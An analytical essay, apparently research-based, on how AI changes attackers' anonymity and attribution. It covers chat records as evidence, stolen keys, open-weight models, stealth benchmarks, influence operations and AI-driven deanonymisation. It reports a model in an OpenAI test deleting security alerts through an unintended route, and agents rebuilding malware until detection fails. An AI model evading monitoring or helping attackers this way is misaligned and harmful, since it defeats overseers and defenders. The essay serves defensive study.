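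The request must identify the account unambiguously, so investigators can't just ask who used ChatGPT to attack a particular company. They need something that leads to the account, such as an email address or perhaps an API key found on a seized server. This may be why AI companies' records don't appear as the first lead in the Japanese and Korean arrests. OpenAI (2026) also accepts civil subpoenas, so a hacked company could in principle seek an attacker's records itself, but it too would have to identify the account.

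Police may also ask for the records too late. If they ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data, it will do so for 90 days and can extend this by another 90 while they get a warrant. OpenAI warns that it may not keep the records without such a request. In the Japanese cases, arrests came 8 to 14 months after the offences. If police found the relevant account only near the end of such an investigation, the chats might already be gone.

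Requests for data are still few but growing fast. OpenAI received 71 of all types in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 794 for the first half of 2026, about 11 times as many. Anthropic received none in the first half of 2025. The table gives the number of requests, with the number that led to disclosure in brackets where the company published it.

| Company and period | Account information | Prompts and replies | Emergency requests |
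|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned about 66,000 accounts for every demand it received for user data. We can't use this ratio to estimate a banned hacker's chance of facing the police, because most bans probably don't involve a crime and the demands cover every kind of investigation. The table also leaves out cases like the Florida one, in which the company initiated contact with the authorities.

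### Chats as evidence

Once police have a suspect, chats can be valuable evidence of the person's intent. 林 and 杨 cite a Washington Post count of at least 12 American criminal or civil cases that used chatbot conversations as evidence over two years. Even people who know how investigations work may confide in a chatbot. A former FBI counterintelligence supervisor is accused of stealing $1 million in cryptocurrency and asking ChatGPT how to leave the country, according to TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto*.

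In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, New York federal judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a legal case, covered a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. Prosecutors hadn't needed Anthropic's help to get them. FBI agents seized devices from a Dallas mansion and found 31 documents on them that Heppner had generated with Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026).

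The ruling leaves some room for protection. According to Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel*, Rakoff suggested that Claude might arguably have acted like a lawyer's agent in other circumstances. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts the decision with one in a federal civil case in Michigan. In that case, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*, the court protected the AI material of someone who had no lawyer.

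These disagreements matter little for the prompts that direct a break-in, because a person who types "recon this" isn't asking for legal advice or preparing for a trial. The disagreements could matter more for someone who later asks a chatbot what to say to the police.

### The privacy objection

The Florida woman said she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff. Many people tell chatbots about their health, families or legal problems. 林 and 杨 report that lawyers and privacy advocates worry users don't realise a company may review these conversations. Some experts in South Korea fear that police will search a suspect's entire chat history and treat unrelated remarks as signs of planning. In the bomb threat case, police were still considering whether words typed only to a chatbot could be an offence.

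The companies answer that they require valid legal process outside emergencies, reject requests that are too broad, and tell users about requests unless there is a legal or safety reason not to. The figures partly support this. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for only one of ten emergency requests, but for 62 of the 75 requests for prompts and replies.

But these answers mostly concern government requests. They do little to meet the objection that a company scans private conversations and can contact the police on its own initiative, as Anthropic did in both threat cases. The number of mistakes is hard to judge. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and reversed 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine appeals. Only a small share of banned users appealed, and a ban presumably gets less scrutiny than a referral to the police. A wrongful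 ban is also much easier to undo than a police visit.

### Stolen keys and resellers

All these ways of identifying a suspect depend on the account belonging to the person who uses it. Anthropic points out that a stolen API key gives an attacker free computing power, something to sell, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks. The hacktivist used only stolen API keys, so the requests arrived mixed in with those of the keys' legitimate owners. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. One set of stolen data contained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

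Anthropic could still describe the campaign in detail, including the number of targets and the tools Claude had helped build, because the prompts passed through its systems. The stolen keys hid who was sending them, and Anthropic published no name for GTG-50029. A company in this position can warn victims and get the keys cancelled, but it may have no name to give the police.

An attacker using someone else's key can still lose this cover by continuing to work on a recognisable project. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks, during which one of them kept building a personal online shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic connected this person to three aliases and described the operators' security as mixed.

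Resellers conceal their customers in a similar way. They buy or steal access to Claude and sell it on, so Anthropic sees the reseller's account and has to guess how many people use it. One relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The reseller may know who paid, but police would first have to find the reseller, and some resellers are criminals themselves. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that connected customers to another model, and stole their Anthropic logins.

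Some legitimate customers also have zero-data-retention arrangements, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts and so can't give them to police. The virologists' platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide content from Anthropic.

Hidden relays have sometimes also made users more visible to Anthropic. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period from people who thought they were using its Kimi model. Requests that DeepSeek relayed exposed working logins for a Russian government database. Anthropic competes with both companies, so independent confirmation would help. If Anthropic is right, an attacker who chose a Chinese company's online service to avoid American monitoring might have sent prompts to an American company anyway.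 Anthropic would have seen those prompts but would not have had an account for the person who wrote them.

### Open-weight models

When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, its developer can't flag the conversation, ban the user or answer a warrant for the chats. How much this limits investigations depends on whether such models are good enough for the attacks people want to carry out.

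Models with published weights are probably capable enough for many simple attacks. The unattended agent that outscored most of the testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues ran on a model from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. Newer models appear much stronger. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot released the new model's weights in November. These scores suggest that Moonshot's precautions removed only a small part of the improvement, though they don't show how often the model would get into a real company.

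Anthropic also warns about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Its own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous hacking abilities even when few of the copied answers concern hacking, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude, but the argument is plausible because general reasoning and coding skills help with hacking.

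Running a model privately doesn't remove every record. The agent may still save a session log on the machine. Large models also need more computing power than most people own, so an attacker may have to rent it from a hosting company. That company will have payment and connection records like those that helped convict Kivimäki, but unlike an AI company, it generally doesn't receive prompts that it could scan for signs of an attack.

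### How much of this visibility may last

None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful hacking tasks, and they may well have kept attackers away. But the attackers still did a lot of damage with weaker models, so an open-weight model only has to match those to be a workable substitute.

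Many novices will probably keep using commercial services for some time because they are convenient. A person who has never used a command line can start with a subscription, and some will keep using their own account because they don't think of it as a risk. People who expect the police to look for them have more reason to switch to stolen keys or private models, so their activity will probably be the first to become harder for the companies to see.

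An AI company can lead police to a user only if that person uses its service through their own account, so small changes in how many attackers use commercial services and how many use their own accounts could add up. Suppose 80 out of 100 novice attackers use commercial services, and three-quarters of those use their own accounts. The companies could help trace 60 of them. If only 60 used commercial services, and half of those used their own accounts, the companies could help trace only 30. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

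Stricter identity checks could slow the decline. Anthropic can already require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country. Such checks would catch some careless people, but criminals have ways around them. A Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report had already defeated identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces, in some cases by taking over sessions that real people had verified. Checks at AI companies also don't affect people who have already downloaded a capable model.

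## Whether AI also improves attackers' operational security

Attackers can hide from AI companies by using stolen API keys or open-weight models. They could also use AI to hide from victims, researchers and police, and some probably already do.

Software can prevent many of the kinds of mistakes attackers have made. According to the charges against Kivimäki, he published his own files because of a faulty command in a script. A coding agent might have caught the fault if he had asked it to check. A program can also run the same check every time, whereas people skip precautions when tired or in a hurry. And a model can explain standard security practice to a beginner who doesn't know what to search for.

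AI can also replace accomplices, which may matter more. Police reached the Seoul suspect through the people who made the group's threats, and two-thirds of the cases in the Cambridge database involved an alleged co-offender. An attacker who gets the same help from a model has fewer people who could inform on him.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes two operations in which Claude did work that once would have needed such a helper. Anthropic linked one of them to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The operator had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his writing style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

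In the other, an operator aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit informants in Syria without knowing any Arabic. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and played the role of an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the messages were convincing. Using Claude meant the operator didn't need a human translator, who could later have become a witness.

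These disguises fooled the people reading the messages, but Anthropic could see both operations being prepared. It found that at least four people behind the Iranian campaign worked for the movement's official media outlets.

### Malware that agents rebuild

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for a Russian espionage group that public reporting links to the well-known hacking group Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

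The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect its malware. When one did, the agents repeatedly altered and rebuilt the malware until no product flagged it. The new version was then ready for use in live attacks. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

Security companies usually slow such groups down by updating their products to recognise each new piece of malware, which forces the developers to rebuild it. If agents can rebuild it quickly, detection delays the attackers much less. Anthropic writes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can deploy them. It doesn't report how often the rebuilt malware escaped detection or for how long.

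This kind of concealment suits AI because a security product gives quick feedback on each attempt, which an agent trying to keep its user anonymous wouldn't get.

Evading detection doesn't hide anyone's identity, though it can delay or prevent the investigation that would reveal it. The relationship is roughly:

chance of identification = chance that someone notices the attack × chance that an investigation then finds the person

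Suppose victims notice 80% of attacks and investigators identify the attacker in 10% of those. The overall chance of being identified is then 8% per attack. If better malware halves the share of attacks that victims notice, that chance falls to 4%, even though investigators still identify the attacker in 10% of the attacks that are noticed.

An extortionist gains much less from better concealment, because he has to tell the victim about the theft to get paid. Vastaamo had noticed nothing for 22 months when Kivimäki emailed the company, so better concealment would have protected him only if he had never asked for money.

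GTG-20006 was also noticed. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the method the group used to infect hotel guests' devices, and Anthropic found that one Russian-speaking operator used the handle "JackPoterz". Neither finding identifies anyone by legal name. The group also had its own collection of malware and experienced people to direct the agents, so a novice may not have the same success.

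### Influence operations that hide their origins

Anthropic lists "increased operational security" as a trend among the influence operations it disrupted, which spread political messages while concealing who is behind them. The operators disguised where they were connecting from and switched between accounts. They had Claude remove signs of machine writing, and they deleted identifying details from documents before delivering them.

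Only some of these precautions count as opsec uplift. People could disguise a connection or open a second account long before language models existed. Removing signs of machine writing takes some skill, but the operators only needed to do it because they used AI. Anthropic gives no count of such precautions in earlier years, so the trend is its investigators' judgement rather than a measurement.

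The precautions often failed to hide operators from Anthropic. It tied seven of the nine influence operations it describes in detail to a named organisation, movement or government. It traced the operator of another to a district of Bangladesh, even though he used 29 accounts. It doesn't know who was responsible for the last, a Kenyan campaign.

Seven out of nine is probably higher than the true success rate, because the count leaves out every operation that Anthropic never found. It is still useful for seeing how the precautions failed:

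- **Iranian propaganda institutions.** The operators used foreign phone numbers and hid their location, because Claude is not available in Iran. They then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles while talking to Claude. Some documents also had the institution's branding in the footer.
- **A French advertising agency.** The agency ran about 70 fake news sites that looked independent and published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. All the sites shared the same hosting set-up, which led Anthropic to a single Claude account.
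- **Officials of the United Arab Emirates.** The operator designed the campaign so that nobody could trace it to its sponsors. But the instruction file that Claude read in every session named the senior officials who were to receive the work.

In the Iranian and Emirati cases, the operators hid their connections but revealed who they were in their conversations with the AI. They seem to have treated those conversations as private, as the "recon this" attacker did when he asked for help with his résumé. They were not beginners at propaganda, and some worked for state institutions, so this habit isn't limited to novices.

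### Frkoo's exposed credentials

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate known as frkoo used AI heavily, and so should have had good operational security if heavy AI use brings it. Frkoo ran a system on ten rented cloud machines that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. A similar system collected keys from software projects on GitHub. The two systems supplied the logins for most of the break-ins that Anthropic attributes to frkoo.

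Frkoo made the same kind of mistake as those developers. Anthropic found that frkoo had exposed a server's address, several Telegram bot access keys and the login for a relay server, at least partly inside a victim's systems. Frkoo must have understood the risk of exposing keys, because frkoo's business depended on finding ones that other people had exposed.

Frkoo's shop for stolen payment cards also had a web address that imitated the French national police. Anthropic believes this was branding for criminal customers, not an attempt to fool victims. It may have helped the shop's reputation, but it also gave the French police another reason to investigate. An AI model could have pointed out that risk, but frkoo might have used the address anyway.

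The case shows that someone can use AI very effectively for attacks and still make basic operational security errors, but it can't establish whether frkoo would have made more of these errors without AI.

### Why precautions might lag behind attacks

Perhaps novices don't ask for help staying hidden. The published accounts of the "recon this" sessions mostly describe requests for targets, break-ins and ransom estimates, but they give no count of requests about the attacker's own safety. The attacker did ask at least one such question, about intruders on his own machine, and it led him to confirm his home IP address, which added to the evidence against him.

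An AI agent also has little information about the rest of a user's life. It can check a script for errors, but it can't detect that the user chose the same nickname on a games forum five years ago or has told a friend about the hacking. An attacker who wanted thorough personal advice would have to describe his accounts, payments and acquaintances, and all of that would then be in the session log too. This limit follows from how agents work, but no published case shows that better-informed advice would have kept an attacker from being caught. Nor does the limit explain the Iranian cases, in which the operators told Claude exactly who they were.

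Precautions also take time. AI can make some of them quicker, but it also makes an hour of attacking more productive, so an attacker gives up more by spending that hour on anything else. After the Seoul suspect adopted AI agents, a day spent covering his tracks would have meant forgoing about 16 times as many victims as before. Frkoo's exposed keys would fit this explanation, since frkoo evidently knew not to expose them, but neither of them has publicly explained their choice of precautions.

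The explanation with the most direct evidence is that people who delegate work to an agent lose track of what it stores. Talos and OALABS both recovered files that attackers' agents had saved, and iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes another exposed server, with records of more than 900 successful exploits by an operation that used Claude Code. An agent can also expose sensitive data while it works. In Dawson and Wood's example, an agent put a raw API key into a file upload.

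The evidence shows that agents keep records and that attackers leave them behind, but not that the attackers were unaware of the records. Some may have known about them and not cared. A researcher could test this by asking ordinary users of coding agents what the software saves and where.

All four explanations apply only if attackers' operational security does lag behind their capability. An attacker who used AI to become very careful would be unlikely to leave a server for researchers to find, so the field cases can't rule out that AI has greatly improved some attackers' operational security. Laboratory tests avoid this problem because the evaluators see every attempt.

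### How evaluators measure stealth

Most of these tests measure whether a model can work inside a computer network without triggering the network's defences. The 2025 evaluation by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closest to testing operational security (opsec). Its opsec challenges covered avoiding discovery, avoiding attribution and adapting to circumstances. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn, and succeeded if it found a hidden piece of text.

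The model solved 40% of the operational security challenges, its highest success rate in any group, but Rodriguez and colleagues don't give the size of each group. If each challenge belonged to only one group, the published percentages and the total of 11 solved out of 50 fit only one set of counts: 6 of 15 for operational security, 3 of 10 for malware development, 1 of 9 for reconnaissance and 1 of 16 for exploiting vulnerabilities.

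The high opsec score would then rest on six solved challenges. With so few, the model's true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The challenges may also have had little to do with anonymity. When the researchers discuss the implications for defenders, they describe this group of challenges as being about keeping access to a system and avoiding detection after a break-in, and they give no separate score for avoiding attribution.

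OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in February, treats stealth as part of a broader skill, consistent operation. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that all of them required this consistency, which lets an attacker do more damage or avoid discovery. It measured consistency by how reliably the model found and exploited fairly simple flaws in web applications, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. The idea is that an attacker who needs fewer attempts gives defenders fewer chances to notice, but the test doesn't measure whether defenders would have detected the attacks.

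OpenAI also ran the model through 15 simulated network attacks, and it passed 12. One of the three it failed was the most direct test of stealth. The model had to work out which actions the network's security software would detect and avoid them, and too many alerts would temporarily lock it out. In early runs it found an unintended way into the alert system and deleted the alerts, but it failed once OpenAI had closed that gap.

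The scoring was generous, because a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A real intruder whom defenders catch on the first attempt may not get 15 more. OpenAI also warns that its simulated networks don't represent well-protected targets, where defenders might discover and interrupt the model.

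Tests by the UK AI Security Institute include some defences but, as described, no human defenders. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports results on two simulated networks that the card describes as similar in difficulty overall. The model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts. On the other network, which had antivirus software on every machine as well as other protections, the model reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished.

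The institute concluded that, if the model already had access, it could attack small company networks with weak security, such as those with no active defences and slow responses to incidents. Antivirus software is an obstacle, but it doesn't investigate a strange login as a security team would. These results therefore provide little evidence of how long the model could keep operating while a security team was looking for it.

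### Evasion scores from 2026

The security company Irregular has tested a series of OpenAI models on short challenges in three areas. Its evasion challenges require the model to avoid detection by security controls and monitoring systems. The table gives average success rates in the order OpenAI or Irregular reported them.

| Model | Reported | Network attack | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Evasion |
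|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 100% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | February 2026 | 68% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later figures | September 2026 | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, the score for vulnerabilities rose from 72% to 100%, while the evasion score stayed almost the same. This is the best evidence that stealth has lagged behind other hacking skills in the models themselves. All the evasion scores fall between 51% and 56%, and GPT-5.6 Sol received both the lowest and the highest.

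Results on individual challenges also show a lack of progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It scored 100% in the other two areas, so the two challenges it never solved must have been about evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 at least once in the July results, although Irregular may have changed some of the challenges between the two evaluations.

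With only 22 challenges across three areas, a steady average could simply reflect the mix of easy and hard tasks. If models always solve about half of the evasion tasks and almost never solve the rest, the score will stay near 50% until a model can solve the hard ones, and then it could jump. Irregular also ran some of the models with different agent software, which can affect the results.

Irregular's conclusions fit the scores, at least up to July. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex says the model's abilities transfer less well to real operations where staying undetected is the top priority. In July, Irregular still found that GPT-5.6 Sol had limitations in "operational security", though OpenAI's summary doesn't define the term.

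Stealth plays a small part in how OpenAI now judges a model's danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model is the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level by developing previously unknown exploits for many well-protected systems, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish. The second route probably requires some stealth, but neither criterion mentions it. The card's six automated cyber tests cover tasks such as exploiting software and analysing programs. OpenAI retired its test of consistency because models had become too good at it. The only evasion score in the cyber section is Irregular's 52%.

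### Testing whether a person stays anonymous

None of these scores measures opsec uplift, because the simulated attacker has no home address, bank account or old nicknames that could identify him. A model could score 100% on evasion while its user paid for the attack server with his own credit card, or score zero while its user remained anonymous. Published accounts have so far not identified the FortiGate attacker, although he left his files in public.

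Trials with human participants could measure opsec, but those already described did not. RAND's trial scored the hacking challenges that people solved, and Yu and colleagues scored the weaknesses that testers found. In Yu and colleagues' trial, testers with AI strayed much more often into systems they had no permission to attack. An attacker who touches many more systems than intended probably leaves more traces, although the researchers did not try to trace anyone.

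A better trial would give each participant a made-up identity, including online accounts, a means of payment and a few acquaintances played by researchers. Participants would then attack laboratory networks for several weeks, and a randomly chosen half would have AI tools. Investigators who didn't know which participants had AI would try to identify each one from the traces they left. The difference in identification rates between the two groups would measure how much AI improved operational security.

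Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose investigators could identify 50% of the people without AI and 40% of those with it. Researchers would need about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI lowered the identification rate to 30%, about 90 per group would be enough. RAND's trial had about 78 per group, so a trial of that size could easily miss a benefit that mattered to a criminal.

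## How AI changes the work of attributing an attack

Investigators usually compare the traces of an attack with those of earlier attacks and ask who had the means and the motive. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* uses the common Diamond Model, which sorts evidence by adversary, capabilities, infrastructure and victim. TrendAI doesn't treat a single clue as enough to attribute an attack, because other attackers can reuse a server, buy malware or copy a deceptive email.

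AI affects some of these clues much more than others.

| Clue | What analysts look for | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent skill | Advanced tools, many techniques, signs of a large team | Much weaker |
| Tools and code habits | Malware or a coding style known from earlier attacks | Weaker |
| Language | Typical errors, comments in code, wording of messages | Weaker in messages to victims, stronger if prompts survive |
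| Working hours | Activity that fits a time zone or an office day | Weaker in victims' logs, stronger if prompts survive |
| Infrastructure | Reused servers, web addresses and payments | Little changed |
| Targets | Victims who matter to a particular government or gang | Weaker when software picks them |

### Apparent skill

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication had stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a case in which sophistication misled analysts, who at first took VoidLink, a piece of malware for Linux servers, for the work of a coordinated team. The malware's planning files described three teams and a schedule of up to 30 weeks.

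The malware was growing much faster than its development schedule allowed. Other files showed that an AI coding tool had generated the plans, and that a single developer had probably produced a working version of more than 88,000 lines in about a week. Check Point could correct its mistake of attributing the malware to a team only because the developer had left the files in an open directory. The developer knew a lot about security, so the case shows an expert passing for a team, which is a smaller step than a novice passing for a government agency.

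Bayes' rule shows what an analyst loses when skill becomes a weaker clue:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more likely a state group is than a lone novice to leave the evidence found. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that a state group was responsible, or odds of 1 to 1, and then finds advanced tools. If state groups were once 20 times more likely than lone novices to use such tools, the finding would have raised the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95%. If they are now only twice as likely, it raises the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%. These ratios are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

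The change matters even more when state attacks are rare. If the analyst starts with a 10% probability that a state was responsible, the same find used to raise it to 69% and now raises it only to 18%. An analyst who still used the old ratio would blame a state for an attack that probably came from a novice.

Crude tools keep more of their value as a clue than advanced tools do. The figures above would be consistent with 80% of state groups using advanced tools and the share of novices using them rising from 4% to 40%. In that case, an investigator who thought there was a 50% chance that a state group was responsible would once have lowered that estimate to 17% after finding only crude tools, and would now lower it to 25%.

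*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The median account holder used AI for 16 distinct attack techniques, which the researchers say might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation five years ago. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the study's risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Because the score measures how worrying an account's activity is, not who owns the account, the study supports Anthropic's statement about attribution only indirectly.

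### Shared tools and imitated techniques

If many attackers download the same tool, its use no longer links one attack to another. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes attacks that used a publicly available AI framework. Two months later, the same site's *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) connected that framework to a break-in that may have nothing else in common with the earlier attacks. In the break-in, at an internet provider, the attacker planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes.

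Criminals copied state groups long before they had AI. In TechTarget's *Case study*, the security researcher Jon DiMaggio describes ransomware gangs taking techniques from published reports on state hackers and using them in their own attacks. AI could make such copying easier, because a model can read the reports and carry out the techniques itself.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the public profiles of five state hacking groups and told it to imitate each in turn on simulated networks. On a company network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques it used appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating. All five imitations began with the same techniques, so a defender could not have told them apart by their early behaviour.

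The study shows that a match with a state group's public profile is weak evidence when anyone can give that profile to an AI agent. The results don't support the researchers' broader conclusion that AI fundamentally undermines attribution by technique. State groups' profiles overlap, so an agent could match one fairly well by doing things that many hackers do. The imitations also lacked the custom malware and concealment that some of the real groups are known for, and an experienced analyst might notice their absence. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI security tools.

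### Who wrote the code or the message

A programmer's habits, such as how they name things or lay out a loop, can identify them. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), language models given one sample of C++ code from each of more than 500 programmers matched new code to the right person 65% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.2% of the time.

When an agent writes the code, many of the stylistic habits in it come from the model. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) therefore treats identifying the human author and identifying the model as separate tasks. It used 32,000 C programs written by eight models. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), software identified the right model out of five with 95.4% accuracy.

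Identifying the model narrows the search much less than identifying the programmer. If a fifth of all attackers use a certain model, an investigator who recognises it is left with a fifth of them as suspects. Recognising the model can still help by showing which company might hold the prompts. But *AICD Bench* (2026) warns that naming the exact model is becoming impractical as the number of models grows, and suggests identifying families of related models instead.

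Similar code is also weaker evidence of a shared author than it used to be. When Check Point's researchers gave VoidLink's plans to an ordinary version of the same coding tool, the model began to produce code that resembled the original. Two unrelated people with the same plans could therefore end up with similar malware. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) advises analysts to assume that AI helped write malware even when they see no sign of it.

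Someone could also plant a false trail by making one model's output look like another's. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered AI-written news summaries so that classifiers would attribute them to another model the researchers had chosen, and succeeded 70.2% of the time. They didn't test malware, so the figure may not apply to code.

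AI can remove much of a person's style from ordinary writing. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained software to recognise authors from their earlier texts, then had an AI assistant heavily rewrite new texts. The table shows how often the software picked the right author.

| Type of text | Authors | Original text | After rewriting | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% | 2% |
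| Workplace email | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% | 5% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 4% |

News writers stayed recognisable because each covered a particular subject. Even with bloggers, when the software could combine several rewritten posts by one person, it picked the right author out of 20 about half the time, which is ten times better than chance. That result would be useful as a lead but weak as evidence of who wrote the posts. The samples were small (80 emails, for example), and the true author was always on the list, which an investigator can't assume.

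Attackers have little reason to have a model polish their prompts, so a session log may contain months of their own unedited writing even if a model wrote every ransom note.

### Language, working hours, servers and targets

In July 2026, an AI-driven attack on Taiwanese government systems compromised at least 85 accounts in four days. Dream, an Israeli security company, recovered 1,395 files from the operation. TechRadar reports that the documentation was in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which is common in Taiwan. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Dream thought the operator worked in Chinese but did not link the campaign to a state or a named group. Paganini (2026) went further than Dream in the headline *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*.

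The script is decent evidence that the operator reads Chinese, but it barely helps an analyst judge whether the operator works for the government, because an intelligence officer and a student in Changsha are about equally likely to use it.

Victims now find it harder to infer an attacker's working hours from the timing of an attack. The Changsha group's agents kept collecting information and looking for vulnerabilities while their owners were away, so the times of their activity would reveal little about when the owners slept. Investigators with a session log can separate what the person typed from what the agents did afterwards, and the typing still follows human hours.

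Automation can make it harder to infer attackers' motives from their targets. For example, the same group's agents scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, but its members concentrated their hands-on break-ins on organisations in China. An analyst might suspect foreign espionage after seeing only the scouting, or ordinary crime after seeing only the break-ins. The targets a person chooses to pursue are probably a better guide to motive than the ones an agent scouts.

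AI has changed infrastructure evidence the least. An attacker still has to connect from somewhere and get servers from someone, and both leave records of the kind that helped convict Kivimäki. AI accounts add a new kind of record, though it can lead to the wrong person if the attacker used a stolen API key.

### AI as an investigator's tool

Investigators can also use AI to connect an anonymous account to a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers turned each user's posts into a description without names, links or usernames, then asked an AI agent to find the person on the web.

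The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67% of the total (its recall), and misidentified 25. It declined to answer for nearly all the others. Of the answers it gave, 90% were right (its precision). Each search cost between $1 and $4.

For larger searches, the researchers built a system with four steps:

1. A language model summarises the identifying details in each account's posts.
2. Software finds the candidates whose summaries are most similar.
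3. A language model compares the best candidates and picks one, or declines.
4. The system ranks its answers by confidence and keeps only those above a chosen threshold.

The next table gives recall when the researchers set the threshold high enough for 99% of the answers to be right. The older method compares fixed attributes, such as employers or film ratings.

| Task | Candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
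|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match Reddit users' earlier posts to their later ones | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums, using only their film reviews | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

People who wrote more were easier to find. In the film test, at 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. AI seems to add less when the data is already in a structured format. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents re-identified people from sparse film ratings 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for an older method.

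Attributing an attack can involve the kind of work that linked Ross Ulbricht, the founder of the Silk Road marketplace, to his old forum posts. An AI model could search thousands of such posts overnight, and it might also help investigators read a long session log.

The precision figures depend on the right person being among the candidates, which investigators often can't know. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

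precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

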